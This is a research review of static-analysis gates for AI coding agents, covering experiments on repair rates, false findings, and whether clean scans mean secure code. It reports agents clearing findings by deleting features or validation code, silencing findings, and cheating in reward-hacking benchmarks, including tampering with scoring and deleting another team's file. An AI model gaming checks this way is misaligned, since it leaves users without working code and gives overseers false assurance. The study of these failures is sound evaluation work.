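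Three Anthropic models, the small Haiku 4.5, the medium Sonnet 5.5 and the large Fable 5.1, did the repairs through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one condition, the agent worked alone and was told to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems the change had introduced. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker configured with each project's rules, and could make a second attempt if any findings remained. Each model worked on every pull request five times per condition, for a total of 125 runs per model and condition on the defective pull requests.

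The main measure counts a run as a repair only if all the planted defects are gone, the code compiles and the new feature is still there. By that measure, Haiku succeeded in 26% of runs when working alone and 69% when given findings. Sonnet's rate rose from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%.

Findings helped most with rules that an agent couldn't see in the code. Before the compile check, the three models working alone had repaired visible defects in 44 of 45 runs, but breaches of architectural rules in only 37 of 135. With findings, they repaired those breaches in 121 of 135. The models seemed able to fix most problems once they knew the rule and where the code broke it.

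More general feedback helped much less. When Wynter gave Haiku and Sonnet comments from GitHub Copilot's code review, which had no special instructions about the projects' rules, neither model's repair rate changed significantly. Nine free analyzers with their default rules detected only 8 of the 31 defects. These results support Lopopolo's practice of turning a project's own rules into checks, which can also save money. Sonnet with findings cost an average of 17 cents per change, while Fable without them cost 91 cents and repaired half as many defects.

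There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops CodeAssure. The checker already had the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and a real project's rules would probably be less complete. Besides the findings, the two conditions also differed in task, since one agent had to review a whole change while the other had to fix a list of problems and could try twice. The experiment covered only one family of models. Most of the defects were breaches of project rules rather than vulnerabilities, so the high repair rates may not apply to security findings.

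### Feature removal

Suppose a shop's code has a schema layer, which defines what an order looks like, and a service layer, which handles stock and payment. A project rule forbids the schema layer from importing anything from the service layer. A pull request adds this file to the schema layer, to stop customers from ordering more than the shop has:

```python
from services.stock import units_left

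class OrderForm:
    def validate(self):
        if self.quantity > units_left(self.item):
            raise ValueError("not enough stock")
```

The first line breaks the rule, and the checker correctly reports it. The agent can clear the finding in at least three ways:

| The agent's change | Finding | Stock check |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the stock check into the service that accepts orders | Gone | Works |
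| Deletes the new file | Gone | Gone |
| Keeps the file but deletes `validate` and the import | Gone | Gone |

Only the first is a repair. The other two are feature removal, and they take less work.

Agents often chose removal in Wynter's experiment. Fable, the largest model, did so in 44 of its 125 runs when it worked alone, compared with 31 for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku. Deleting a new file literally obeys an instruction to fix any problems a pull request introduces. Wynter suggests that more capable agents may be more willing to take drastic action, but didn't test this.

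Counting deletions as fixes can badly distort a fix rate. The planted defects were gone in 80% of Fable's runs and 72% of Sonnet's, which makes Fable look like the better reviewer. Without the deletions and the repairs that didn't compile, the rates were nearly equal, at 45% for Fable and 46% for Sonnet. Amazon's method would have counted dozens of these deletions as fixes.

CodeAssure has a check for this. If the agent removes a file that the pull request added, the checker reports the removal as a new finding and the agent can put the feature back. Wynter ran the experiment again with this deletion check turned off and everything else the same. Each cell below is out of 125 runs:

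| | Working alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: repaired | 32 | 67 | 86 |
| Haiku: feature removed | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet: repaired | 57 | 87 | 113 |
| Sonnet: feature removed | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable: repaired | 56 | 106 | 116 |
| Fable: feature removed | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, correct findings barely reduced how often Sonnet removed features, and Haiku removed them more often than when it worked alone. The last two columns are the study's most reliable comparison because the agents had identical instructions. The check clearly raised the repair rate for Haiku and Sonnet. For Fable the gain was small enough to be chance, partly because some of the files Fable kept and rewrote didn't compile, and the agents had no compiler to catch the errors. The check also raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%, since agents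 needed more second attempts.

The deletion check works on whole files, so it misses the third change in the shop example. This happened with two Python pull requests that broke a similar layering rule. In 21 runs across the experiment, agents deleted the validation code from a file and kept the rest. Wynter found these cases only by inspecting the changes afterwards, and recommends extending the check to functions.

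Another option is to restrict what the agent can do. In an earlier study by Wynter, deleting a file required someone's approval, which an unattended agent couldn't get, and repair rates were 91% to 100%. The two studies used different changes, so the restriction may explain only part of the difference.

### Correct changes and incomplete findings

The 5 clean pull requests had nothing to fix. Working alone, Haiku still made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25, while Fable made them in 20 and deleted the feature in the other 5. When CodeAssure reported no findings, none of the three models changed the code in any run.

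This gap may come from the agents' instructions rather than the findings. The agents working alone were told to look for problems and fix them, which seems to have led them to assume that problems existed. The others were told to fix the listed findings, and the list was empty. Copilot's comments also led Haiku and Sonnet to edit the clean changes in 12 of 15 runs each. An open-ended request to review and repair a change carries a risk separate from overcompliance with wrong findings.

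A correct finding can also lead an agent to fix too little. One pull request added a required parameter to a shared function, as if `ship(order)` had become `ship(order, warehouse)`, but left four existing calls without the new value. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In 4 of 5 runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped. CodeAssure reported nothing more, so those runs ended with three broken calls. Without CodeAssure, Haiku had repaired the defect in all five runs. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value, which made every call valid again.

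Haiku did worse with a partly correct report than with no report. The smallest model treated the findings as a complete list, whereas a programmer who learns of one broken call might well search for others. Wynter suggests that checkers report every affected location, including less certain ones, and that instructions ask the agent to look for related problems. The first suggestion conflicts with Google's preference for few, highly reliable findings. The added instructions would have to be narrow, because the agents with the broadest instructions were the ones that kept editing correct code.

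### Three tests for a repair

In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) put stricter conditions on each repair and used findings from real code. They ran the analyzer SonarQube on open-source Java projects and sampled 1,000 findings covering 291 rules. Their agent, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, repaired the code for findings it judged valid and added suppressions for those it judged false.

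The system accepted a change only if it passed three tests:

1. The project compiles.
2. SonarQube no longer reports the original finding and reports no new ones.
3. The project's own test suite passes.

After a failure, the agent received the error and tried again. One finding concerned a program that unpacked archive files without limits, so an attacker could send a small file that expands to an enormous size. The agent added limits on file size and compression ratio, but its first attempts didn't compile. Once the code compiled, SonarQube reported a new finding because the repair repeated the same text several times. The agent corrected that, but two of the project's tests then failed because they exceeded the new compression limit. The agent raised the limit and the change passed.

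Overall, 968 changes (96.8%) passed, including 303 suppressions. Joos and colleagues call the changes that passed "plausible" fixes. When the agent judged a finding valid and tried to repair it, 665 of 696 changes (95.6%) passed.

Passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct result. One of the researchers inspected the outcome for 291 findings, one for each rule, and judged 251 of them correct, or 86.3%. In 19 of the failures, the agent dismissed a valid finding as false. The three tests can't catch this mistake because a suppression comment silences the finding and changes nothing else. Of the 178 code repairs that responded to valid findings and passed the tests, 8 were wrong.

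Joos and colleagues also removed the tests one at a time, to see how many changes each version would accept that all three tests together would have rejected:

| Tests applied | Bad changes accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 249 |
| Compiling only | 123 |
| Compiling and SonarQube | 9 |

Running the analyzer again made a large difference, while the project's tests added little, probably because of the type of finding. About 88% of the 1,000 findings were "code smells", which concern style and maintainability, and repairing those seldom changes what a program does. Only 12 were vulnerabilities. The agent also had no tool for deleting files, so the study provides little evidence about the most common kind of removal in Wynter's experiment.

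A gate that allows no new findings can reject many good repairs if the agent gets only one attempt. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined language models' repairs to Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud servers and permissions. In the study, a repair is deceptive if it clears the targeted finding without achieving the intended security. New findings appeared in 90.0% of the deceptive repairs and 43.5% of the good ones, and the gate would reject all of these on the first attempt. Rejecting good repairs matters less when the agent can try again, as it could in CodeCureAgent, where a repair took about four minutes and cost 3 cents on average.

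### Why security patches are harder

Agents seem good at repairing vulnerabilities that have one standard remedy. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), the best model repaired 90% of a set of simple flaws. Models did best on flaws with a single well-known fix, such as using a parameterized query to prevent SQL injection. The study scored repairs by checking whether a secure code pattern had replaced an insecure one, so it doesn't show that the repaired programs worked.

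1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results on harder cases. The company, which makes a password manager, chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including flaws in Linux and Chrome, whose full repair required changes in several places. It had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the published fix. The other 6,080 divided as follows:

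| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behavior | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When prompts gave carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, 31% of patches were fully successful, compared with 15% when prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. Accurate findings therefore helped, but most patches were still not fully successful.

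Over a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In the AI framework Spring AI, for instance, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions, letting an attacker run code. Both models often wrote patches that neutralized certain characters in the input. This may stop the known attack, but another input might still get through. The better repair replaces the component with a restricted version. Excluding the fragile patches, 1Password puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

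The grading was unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, lists several limitations from the full paper. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches repeated a bug from the maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught only 24 of them. Missing these bugs would make the success rate too high. The paper also doesn't compare the models with human programmers, who made the same mistake in Linux. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back.

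The 26% figure is therefore a rough result for two models on six difficult bugs. But *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reached a similar figure without relying on models' grades. It tested whether an input that triggered each vulnerability still did so after the patch, and found 24.8% of patches fully correct.

An agent can also stop an attack by damaging the feature that the attacker used. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in applications that pass a language model's output to a sensitive operation. On average, 72.3% of generated patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal behavior. Depending on the agent, 11.3% to 24.8% of failed repairs blocked the attack but broke legitimate functions. This resembles feature removal, but the file and most of its code remain, so a search for deleted files wouldn't detect it.

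Even when a patch blocks a saved attack, such as one Codex Security can supply, the vulnerability may remain. *P2Patch* (2026) continued to attack programs after a patch had blocked the original attack. In 41% of its runs, another attack later succeeded through the same vulnerability. Rerunning a saved attack helps detect whether an old problem has returned, but a patch written to stop that one attack can pass the test without removing the cause.

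### Models that cheat

An agent that removes a feature may have misread an instruction. In other cases, an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is judged, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

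Cheating rates vary widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. A gate that works well with one model could therefore fail often after a team switches to another, even if the gate's rules stay the same.

A low cheating rate doesn't mean that a model will preserve features. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), puts Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate at 4.1%, citing Gray Swan. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, removed the feature in 35% of Wynter's runs without findings. The versions and tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But an agent told only to fix the problems in a change can delete a file without exploiting anything, so even a model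 that seldom cheats needs a deletion check.

The way a gate describes success can also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Vaid didn't test whether feature removal spreads in the same way. If it does, each removal that a gate lets through could encourage more removals wherever agents can read earlier pull requests.

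### What "fixed" has to mean

A gate that treats a missing finding as a fix will accept many bad repairs. When Sonnet had findings but no deletion check, it removed the planted defects in 121 of 125 runs, but only 87 of those changes compiled and kept the feature. A gate that checked only for the defects would have accepted the other 34.

For a change written by an agent, "fixed" should mean at least that:

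- the checker reports neither the original finding nor a new one, and the agent hasn't silenced it with a suppression or a change to the rules;
- the code compiles and passes the tests as they stood before the repair;
- whatever the pull request was supposed to add still works.

The condition about tests is needed because an agent that can edit the tests can weaken them. Some edits are correct, though: CodeCureAgent once fixed a test that mishandled Windows line endings, and a gate that still used the old test would have rejected a good repair. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose such edits but have a person approve them.

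Keeping the feature is the hardest condition to check automatically. A simple search for deleted files prevented most removals in Wynter's experiment, but it doesn't show whether the remaining code works. A test of the new feature can show this if it is written before the agent sees any findings. In the shop example, the test would order more items than the shop has and check that the order is refused. It would fail if the agent deleted `validate`, even if the file were still there. But many small changes have no effect that a test can detect, so Wynter didn't run project tests.

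A security repair must also block different attacks on the same weakness, as well as the original one. No set of attacks is complete, so an expert still needs to judge whether the patch for a difficult vulnerability removes the cause.

Deleting a feature is occasionally the right response to a correct finding, for instance when the feature should never have existed. A gate can allow for this by recording the removal as a separate outcome and reporting it to whoever asked for the feature.

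## How agents respond to false findings, and what error rate a gate can bear

A developer who ignores a false finding leaves working code intact, but an agent that obeys it may break the code. Lunghi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of this damage. They had three open-weight models, which anyone can download, write Python programs while an analyzer checked the code. Two of the models come from the older Qwen2.5 family and have 14 and 72 billion parameters. The third, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, is much larger. The three benchmarks differ in how well an analyzer's findings match real problems:

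- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analyzers flag typical solutions.
- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, and analyzers rarely flag the solutions.
- BaxBench has 84 server applications, and the most common finding contradicts the task.

The main method, Steering, runs Semgrep after each line and deletes flagged code. It adds the finding and a recommended fix to the user's message, and tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. A second method, Comment, inserts the analyzer's message into the code as a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue". Lunghi and colleagues also tested repair loops, in which the model writes a complete program and then revises it for up to five rounds.

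### A network setting that the task required

BaxBench runs each server in a container, an isolated environment, and tests it from outside. The server therefore has to accept outside connections, which a Python program can arrange like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

The address `0.0.0.0` makes a server listen on all the machine's network interfaces. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can accidentally expose a private server to the internet. The usual fix is `127.0.0.1`, which accepts connections only from the same machine. In BaxBench, this fix leaves the server running but unreachable.

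With Steering, this rule interrupted the models in 83 cases where the program written without guidance had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, although they were prompted to put the task first. Two of the three models never kept it. A repair loop called FDSP did even more damage, cutting the share of working BaxBench programs from 65.9% to 2.4% for DeepSeek and reducing it to zero for both Qwen models.

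An agent could easily miss this mistake, because a test on the same machine can still connect to the server. The failure appears only after deployment. BaxBench's attacks can't reach the server either, so the broken program looks more secure.

DeepSeek complied less with a rule against fetching web addresses that the program computes at run time. An attacker can sometimes use such a program to reach a private server, but many RiskyPy tasks require the program to fetch these addresses. DeepSeek kept this behavior in 53.4% of cases.

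The way a finding reaches the model also seems to matter. Only 48.0% of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs worked with Steering, compared with 68.3% with Comment. Slightly more programs worked with Comment than without guidance, but Semgrep flagged about as many in both cases, so DeepSeek apparently ignored most of the comments about the network setting. Steering placed the finding more prominently and added a recommended fix, and the experiment can't show which change mattered.

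### Solved, broke, silenced or did nothing

To see what Steering achieved, Lunghi and colleagues compared each program with the one the same model had written without guidance. For every rule that interrupted a program, they recorded one of five outcomes:

- **Solved:** the finding is gone, and a program that was insecure now works and is secure.
- **Broke:** the original program worked, but the new one doesn't.
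- **Silenced:** the finding is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- **Did nothing:** the rule still flags the program, or the original was already secure.
- **Already broken:** the original program didn't work.

| | Solved | Broke | Silenced | Did nothing | Already broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 24 | 9 | 60 | 12 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 51 | 20 | 204 | 30 | 320 |
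| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 32 | 28 | 220 | 10 | 354 |

Only DeepSeek solved more cases than it broke. The totals for the last two models are larger partly because they attempted every task three times.

These labels undercount the harm from false findings. "Did nothing" takes priority over the other labels, so it covers any program that was secure to begin with, even if the model then broke it. For the network rule, the models removed the setting from 79 working programs, but the "broke" count is only 38, so at least 41 of the removals must be counted under "did nothing".

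The labels can also exaggerate the harm a rule does, because they describe the whole program. If several rules interrupted a program and one repair broke it, the failure counts against all of those rules.

### Local substitutions and restructuring

Some findings need only a small change. Python's standard XML parser is vulnerable to malicious files that expand until they exhaust the computer's memory. A program that begins with

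```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET
```

can usually import `defusedxml.ElementTree` instead, and the rest of the code stays the same.

A finding about `eval` is harder to fix. `eval` runs any text as Python code, so a calculator that calls `eval(formula)` will also run any code a visitor types in. To replace `eval` safely, the model has to write code that reads numbers and operators, applies the operators in the right order and rejects everything else.

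The next table gives the percentage of cases that each model solved minus the percentage it broke:

| What the rule flags | What a fix requires | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | A different library | −6.1 | +3.0 | +28.3 |
| `eval` | New code to interpret the input | −31.6 | −33.3 | +63.6 |
| `pickle`, a storage format that can run code when loaded | A different format | −50.0 | −21.4 | +41.7 |
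| Text passed to the system's command line | A rebuilt command | −27.8 | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| The required network setting | No fix is possible | −25.9 | −15.9 | −23.1 |

The XML rule was the only one that helped more than one model. The Qwen models could remove `eval` but often failed to build a working replacement, and the larger one did no better. Semgrep's severity labels didn't predict the results. Semgrep classes both the XML and command-line findings as errors, but the XML rule helped the most across models, while the command-line rule had a negative score on all three.

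This is a narrow sample. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted any program, and the `pickle` figures come from 6, 14 and 12 cases. Even so, Lunghi and colleagues sensibly recommend forwarding only findings with a local, unambiguous fix. Google set a similar condition for checks that break a build.

### Precision close to the base rate

The table shows the precision of the findings for each model and benchmark, followed by the base rate of insecurity among working programs:

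| | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 60.0% / 56.6% | 61.2% / 58.0% | 47.6% / 45.5% |
| SecEvalPlus | 83.3% / 87.3% | 80.0% / 81.1% | 75.0% / 62.0% |
| BaxBench | 70.0% / 66.7% | 68.0% / 61.2% | 38.6% / 41.0% |

For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on SecEvalPlus, 80% precision is slightly below the base rate. The largest improvement over the base rate, 13 points for DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, is based on about a dozen flagged programs.

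Even on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favorable to the analyzers, 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure. The proportion of useless findings may be higher, since a flagged program can be insecure for a reason unrelated to the finding. The RiskyPy figures also depend on a language model's security labels. When two experts labeled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33.

The study used Semgrep and a second analyzer, Bandit, without tuning their rules for the tasks. A company that removes bad rules, as Google does, should get better precision, but a team that connects an agent to an analyzer's default rules may get findings like these.

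### Full agents and mistaken reports

The models in this study wrote single files and couldn't run their programs or look at other code. An agent that could do both might notice that a server had become unreachable. In tests, full agents have often acted on other kinds of mistaken input.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents, including Claude Code and Codex, 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these edits were harmless, and the study didn't measure how many broke something.

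Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, did measure breakage, using Google's Gemini models. When a simulated user complained about correct code without naming a failing case, agents edited files after 56% to 80% of the complaints. In another test, an agent finished a patch and then received a complaint about one requirement. When the complaint was mistaken, meaning a hidden test showed that the patch already met the requirement, four models broke the requirement 9% to 21% of the time.

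Agents edited correct code far more often than they broke it, and they broke it much less often than with the network rule. However, these complaints were vague. An analyzer's finding may persuade agents more because it identifies a line and a rule.

A finding can also become false while an agent works. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to encode text by shifting each letter four places but shifted it 12. A model corrected the program, then changed the shift back to 12 when it received the old error report again. In a larger test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given outdated reports, compared with 4 of 135 when the reports described the current code. A gate should therefore discard old findings and rerun its checks after every edit.

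Clear instructions can sometimes prevent these mistakes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects whose written rules contradicted the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated rules in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the rules anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the rules in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Adding one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code raised the share of choices that did so from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed.

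This result is hard to reconcile with the network setting, where telling the models to put the task first barely helped. The agents in the later experiment used much stronger models, which may explain the difference. Xu and Wu also argue that models learn to rank instructions above tool results. Steering put its findings in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, so the models may have given them too much weight.

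Moving findings into tool results probably wouldn't be enough. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from web searches, code execution and a helper model. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web searches. Some did so after questioning the result or even working out the right answer.

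### A threshold for forwarding findings

A simple calculation shows how accurate findings have to be before a gate should forward them to an agent. Let $p$ be the chance that a finding is true, $s$ the chance that the agent fixes a true finding soundly, and $b$ the chance that it breaks the code in response to a false one. $B$ is the benefit of a sound fix and $H$ is the harm from broken code. Forwarding the finding does more good than harm on average if

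$$p\,s\,B > (1-p)\,b\,H, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{bH}{sB+bH}$$

The numbers in the table are illustrative. A $b$ of 0.2 is near the top of the range Bui measured, and 0.95 is the rate at which models removed the network setting.

| Chance of a sound fix, $s$ | Chance of breaking code, $b$ | Harm compared with benefit | Findings that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Equal | More than 18% |
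| 0.9 | 0.95 | Equal | More than 51% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Equal | More than 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | Equal | More than 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | One tenth | More than about 10% |

No single error rate suits every gate. DeepSeek's 47.6% precision on RiskyPy would be good enough for the first row but not for the second. The harm from broken code is small if a test catches it within seconds, and much larger if customers discover it after deployment. For a developer who ignores false findings, $b$ is close to zero, so the limit depends on the developer's attention instead, as in Google's 10% rule.

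Gao and colleagues derive a condition for deciding whether an agent should revise its code again. If a revision fixes a wrong program with probability $\alpha$ and breaks a correct one with probability $\beta$, another revision does more harm than good on average once the probability that the program is already correct exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This matches the formula above when benefit and harm are equal.

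The calculation leaves out agents that break code while trying to fix a real problem. If $f$ is the chance of that, the condition becomes

$$p\,(sB - fH) > (1-p)\,b\,H$$

If benefit and harm are equal and $f$ is at least as large as $s$, no precision is high enough. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was in this position with `eval`. Among initially insecure programs, it solved 2 cases and broke 23. A team using that model would do better to send `eval` findings to a person or a stronger model.

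### Filtering before the agent sees a finding

Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing findings that conflict with the task before passing the rest to the model, because an instruction to ignore bad findings wasn't enough. A team that runs its servers in containers can easily do this for the network setting by turning the rule off for those projects.

Findings that are wrong about what the code does need a different filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system called EVIDENT, in which a language model writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the flagged code. A conventional analysis then determines whether the reported error can occur. On 200 findings from Android device drivers, of which 40 were real bugs, EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false findings and kept every real bug. When the language model made the decision instead,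 every model tested missed real bugs.

This raised precision from 20% to between 33% and 41%. In the illustration with $s = 0.9$ and equal harm and benefit, that is comfortably high enough for an agent that breaks code after a fifth of false findings, but still too low for one that breaks code after nearly all of them.

### Fix the code or justify it

Lunghi and colleagues propose requiring a model to either fix flagged code or justify it against the specification. An agent could quote the requirement that the server listen on `0.0.0.0`, and the gate could automatically check that the quotation appears in the task. Böckeler's lint messages already allow something similar, since an agent can keep flagged code if it records a reason.

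The proposal is untested, but there is evidence that models can recognize false findings when asked to. *Trusting the Tool* asked models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable and gave them notes from an analyzer, some of them false. When a note wrongly reported that a safety check was missing, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the same model that usually removed the network setting, disputed the note in 75% of its answers. A model may have more reason to look for the missing check when it is asked for a judgment than when it is asked for code.

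The option to leave code alone seems to matter too. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce each bug first and make no changes if it was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. Telling them to reproduce the bug without mentioning this option didn't help.

The same instruction made the agents more likely to leave code unchanged when a bug was only partly fixed. Sonnet wrongly did so in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. Bui found a similar problem with instructions to stand firm, which led one model to ignore 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work.

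Letting an agent contest findings therefore lowers both $b$ and $s$. *Trusting the Tool* reports that an older DeepSeek model, checking notes one by one, rejected 79% of the false reports of missing checks but also 45% of the accurate ones. If an agent contesting findings had the same rejection rates, $s$ would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5 and $b$ from 0.95 to about 0.2. With equal harm and benefit, this would reduce the required precision from 51% to 29%. But if more than about 65% of findings were true, the agent would do more good without the option to contest them. The exact cutoff is unreliable because these numbers mix results from different models and tasks. Still, it seems better to offer the option for doubtful rules and withhold it for very reliable ones.

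Agents also make the opposite mistake of defending false findings. Xiong and Zhang found that agents often assumed the worst when judging an analyzer's findings. In 12 of 47 cases involving weak encryption, the agents reported an algorithm that the program could never reach.

Agents can do less damage in response to false findings if they first record what they believe about their work. Bui had agents write down their main claims about the code, with a confidence level for each, before they read any complaint. This reduced the rate at which the four models broke correct requirements from 9–21% to 0–9%. In a related test on reports and calculations, agents spoiled 54.7% of correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. Recording the claims and supporting checks beforehand lowered this to 12.0%, but doing so after reading the complaint lowered it only to 45.3%. A gate could have the agent list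 the task's requirements, and how it tested each one, before showing it any findings.

Someone still has to check the justification, and a second language model may be a poor choice. A justification is a claim that the code is fine, and *Trusting the Tool* found that models usually examine such claims less carefully. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash disputed only 39% of false assurances that a safety check existed. Checking each claim in a separate request helped the older DeepSeek model, which then recognized 66% of vulnerable functions despite the false assurances, up from 54%. Another model improved less, and its improvement could have been due to chance.

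The closest existing system is CodeCureAgent, from Joos and colleagues, which suppresses findings it judges false but sometimes dismisses valid ones. A justification that must quote a requirement would be easier to check than a verdict alone, but it wouldn't work for every false finding. If an analyzer wrongly reports that a visitor's input can reach a command, the specification will probably contain nothing about it. The agent would have to show from the code, or with a test, that the input never reaches the command.

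## Whether a clean scan means secure code

When a scan reports nothing, the agent has no finding to fix or dispute, and the change proceeds. Whether that is safe depends on what the analyzer missed. Analyzers have always missed bugs, but this matters more when the code is written by an agent trying to pass the gate.

Suppose a change contains ten vulnerabilities and the analyzer can detect four. If a programmer submits the change as it is, a reviewer sees four findings and knows the code needs attention. If an agent fixes those four first, the code is safer, but the report is clean and the reviewer gets no warning about the other six. If the agent instead rewrites the flagged lines so that the rules no longer match, the report is also clean, but all ten vulnerabilities remain.

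When agents write the code, fewer people may be there to notice the flaws an analyzer misses. Lopopolo's team, for example, does most of its human review after the merge. Lunghi and colleagues point out that developers make up for an analyzer's gaps with review and testing, whereas in an automated loop the whole system misses what the analyzer misses.

### How much analyzers miss

Lunghi and colleagues measured recall on working programs that the models wrote without guidance. On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs, depending on the model. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the DeepSeek programs that an exploit could break. On RiskyPy, recall was 80.0% to 93.8%.

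The range is wide because RiskyPy is weighted toward code that analyzers flag, while many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match. Neither benchmark is a representative sample of ordinary software, so a company can't use either to estimate recall on its own code.

Recall alone doesn't show what a clean scan is worth. Let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are insecure, $r$ the analyzer's recall, and $f$ the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The chance that a program with a clean scan is insecure is

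$$P(\text{insecure} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the analyzer flags secure and insecure programs equally often, so that $r = f$, this is simply $\pi$, and the scan has told the team nothing. For DeepSeek's programs, the study's percentages give:

| | Recall | Insecure, all working programs | Insecure, programs with a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2% | 62.0% | 61.5% |
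| BaxBench | 32.4% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 93.8% | 45.5% | 27.3% |

Programs with a clean scan were noticeably more likely to be secure only on RiskyPy, where just 22 of DeepSeek's 211 working programs had a clean scan.

Recall also limits what an agent can achieve by fixing findings. Even if an agent perfectly repaired every flagged program on SecEvalPlus, more than 94% of the insecure programs would remain. Fixing only the findings could leave even more of them insecure, because a flagged program can have other weaknesses too. On RiskyPy, perfect repairs would have left about 3% of DeepSeek's working programs insecure, but about 22% were still insecure with the Steering method.

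### Clean programs and secure programs

The RiskyPy results show that clean scans can become more common without a matching rise in secure code. Four of the study's methods gave the model an analyzer's findings: Comment, Steering and two versions of the FDSP repair loop. Testing each method with three models gave 12 comparisons with unguided programs. The share of programs that worked and had a clean scan rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the independent judge, rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek, by 13.7 points for FDSP and 11.9 for Steering.

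The smallest model's results with the Semgrep version of FDSP help explain the gap. These are counts out of 73 tasks:

| | Without guidance | With the repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 53 | 34 |
| Works and has a clean scan | 13 | 34 |
| Works and is secure | 23 | 20 |
| Works and has a clean scan, but is insecure | 6 | 14 |

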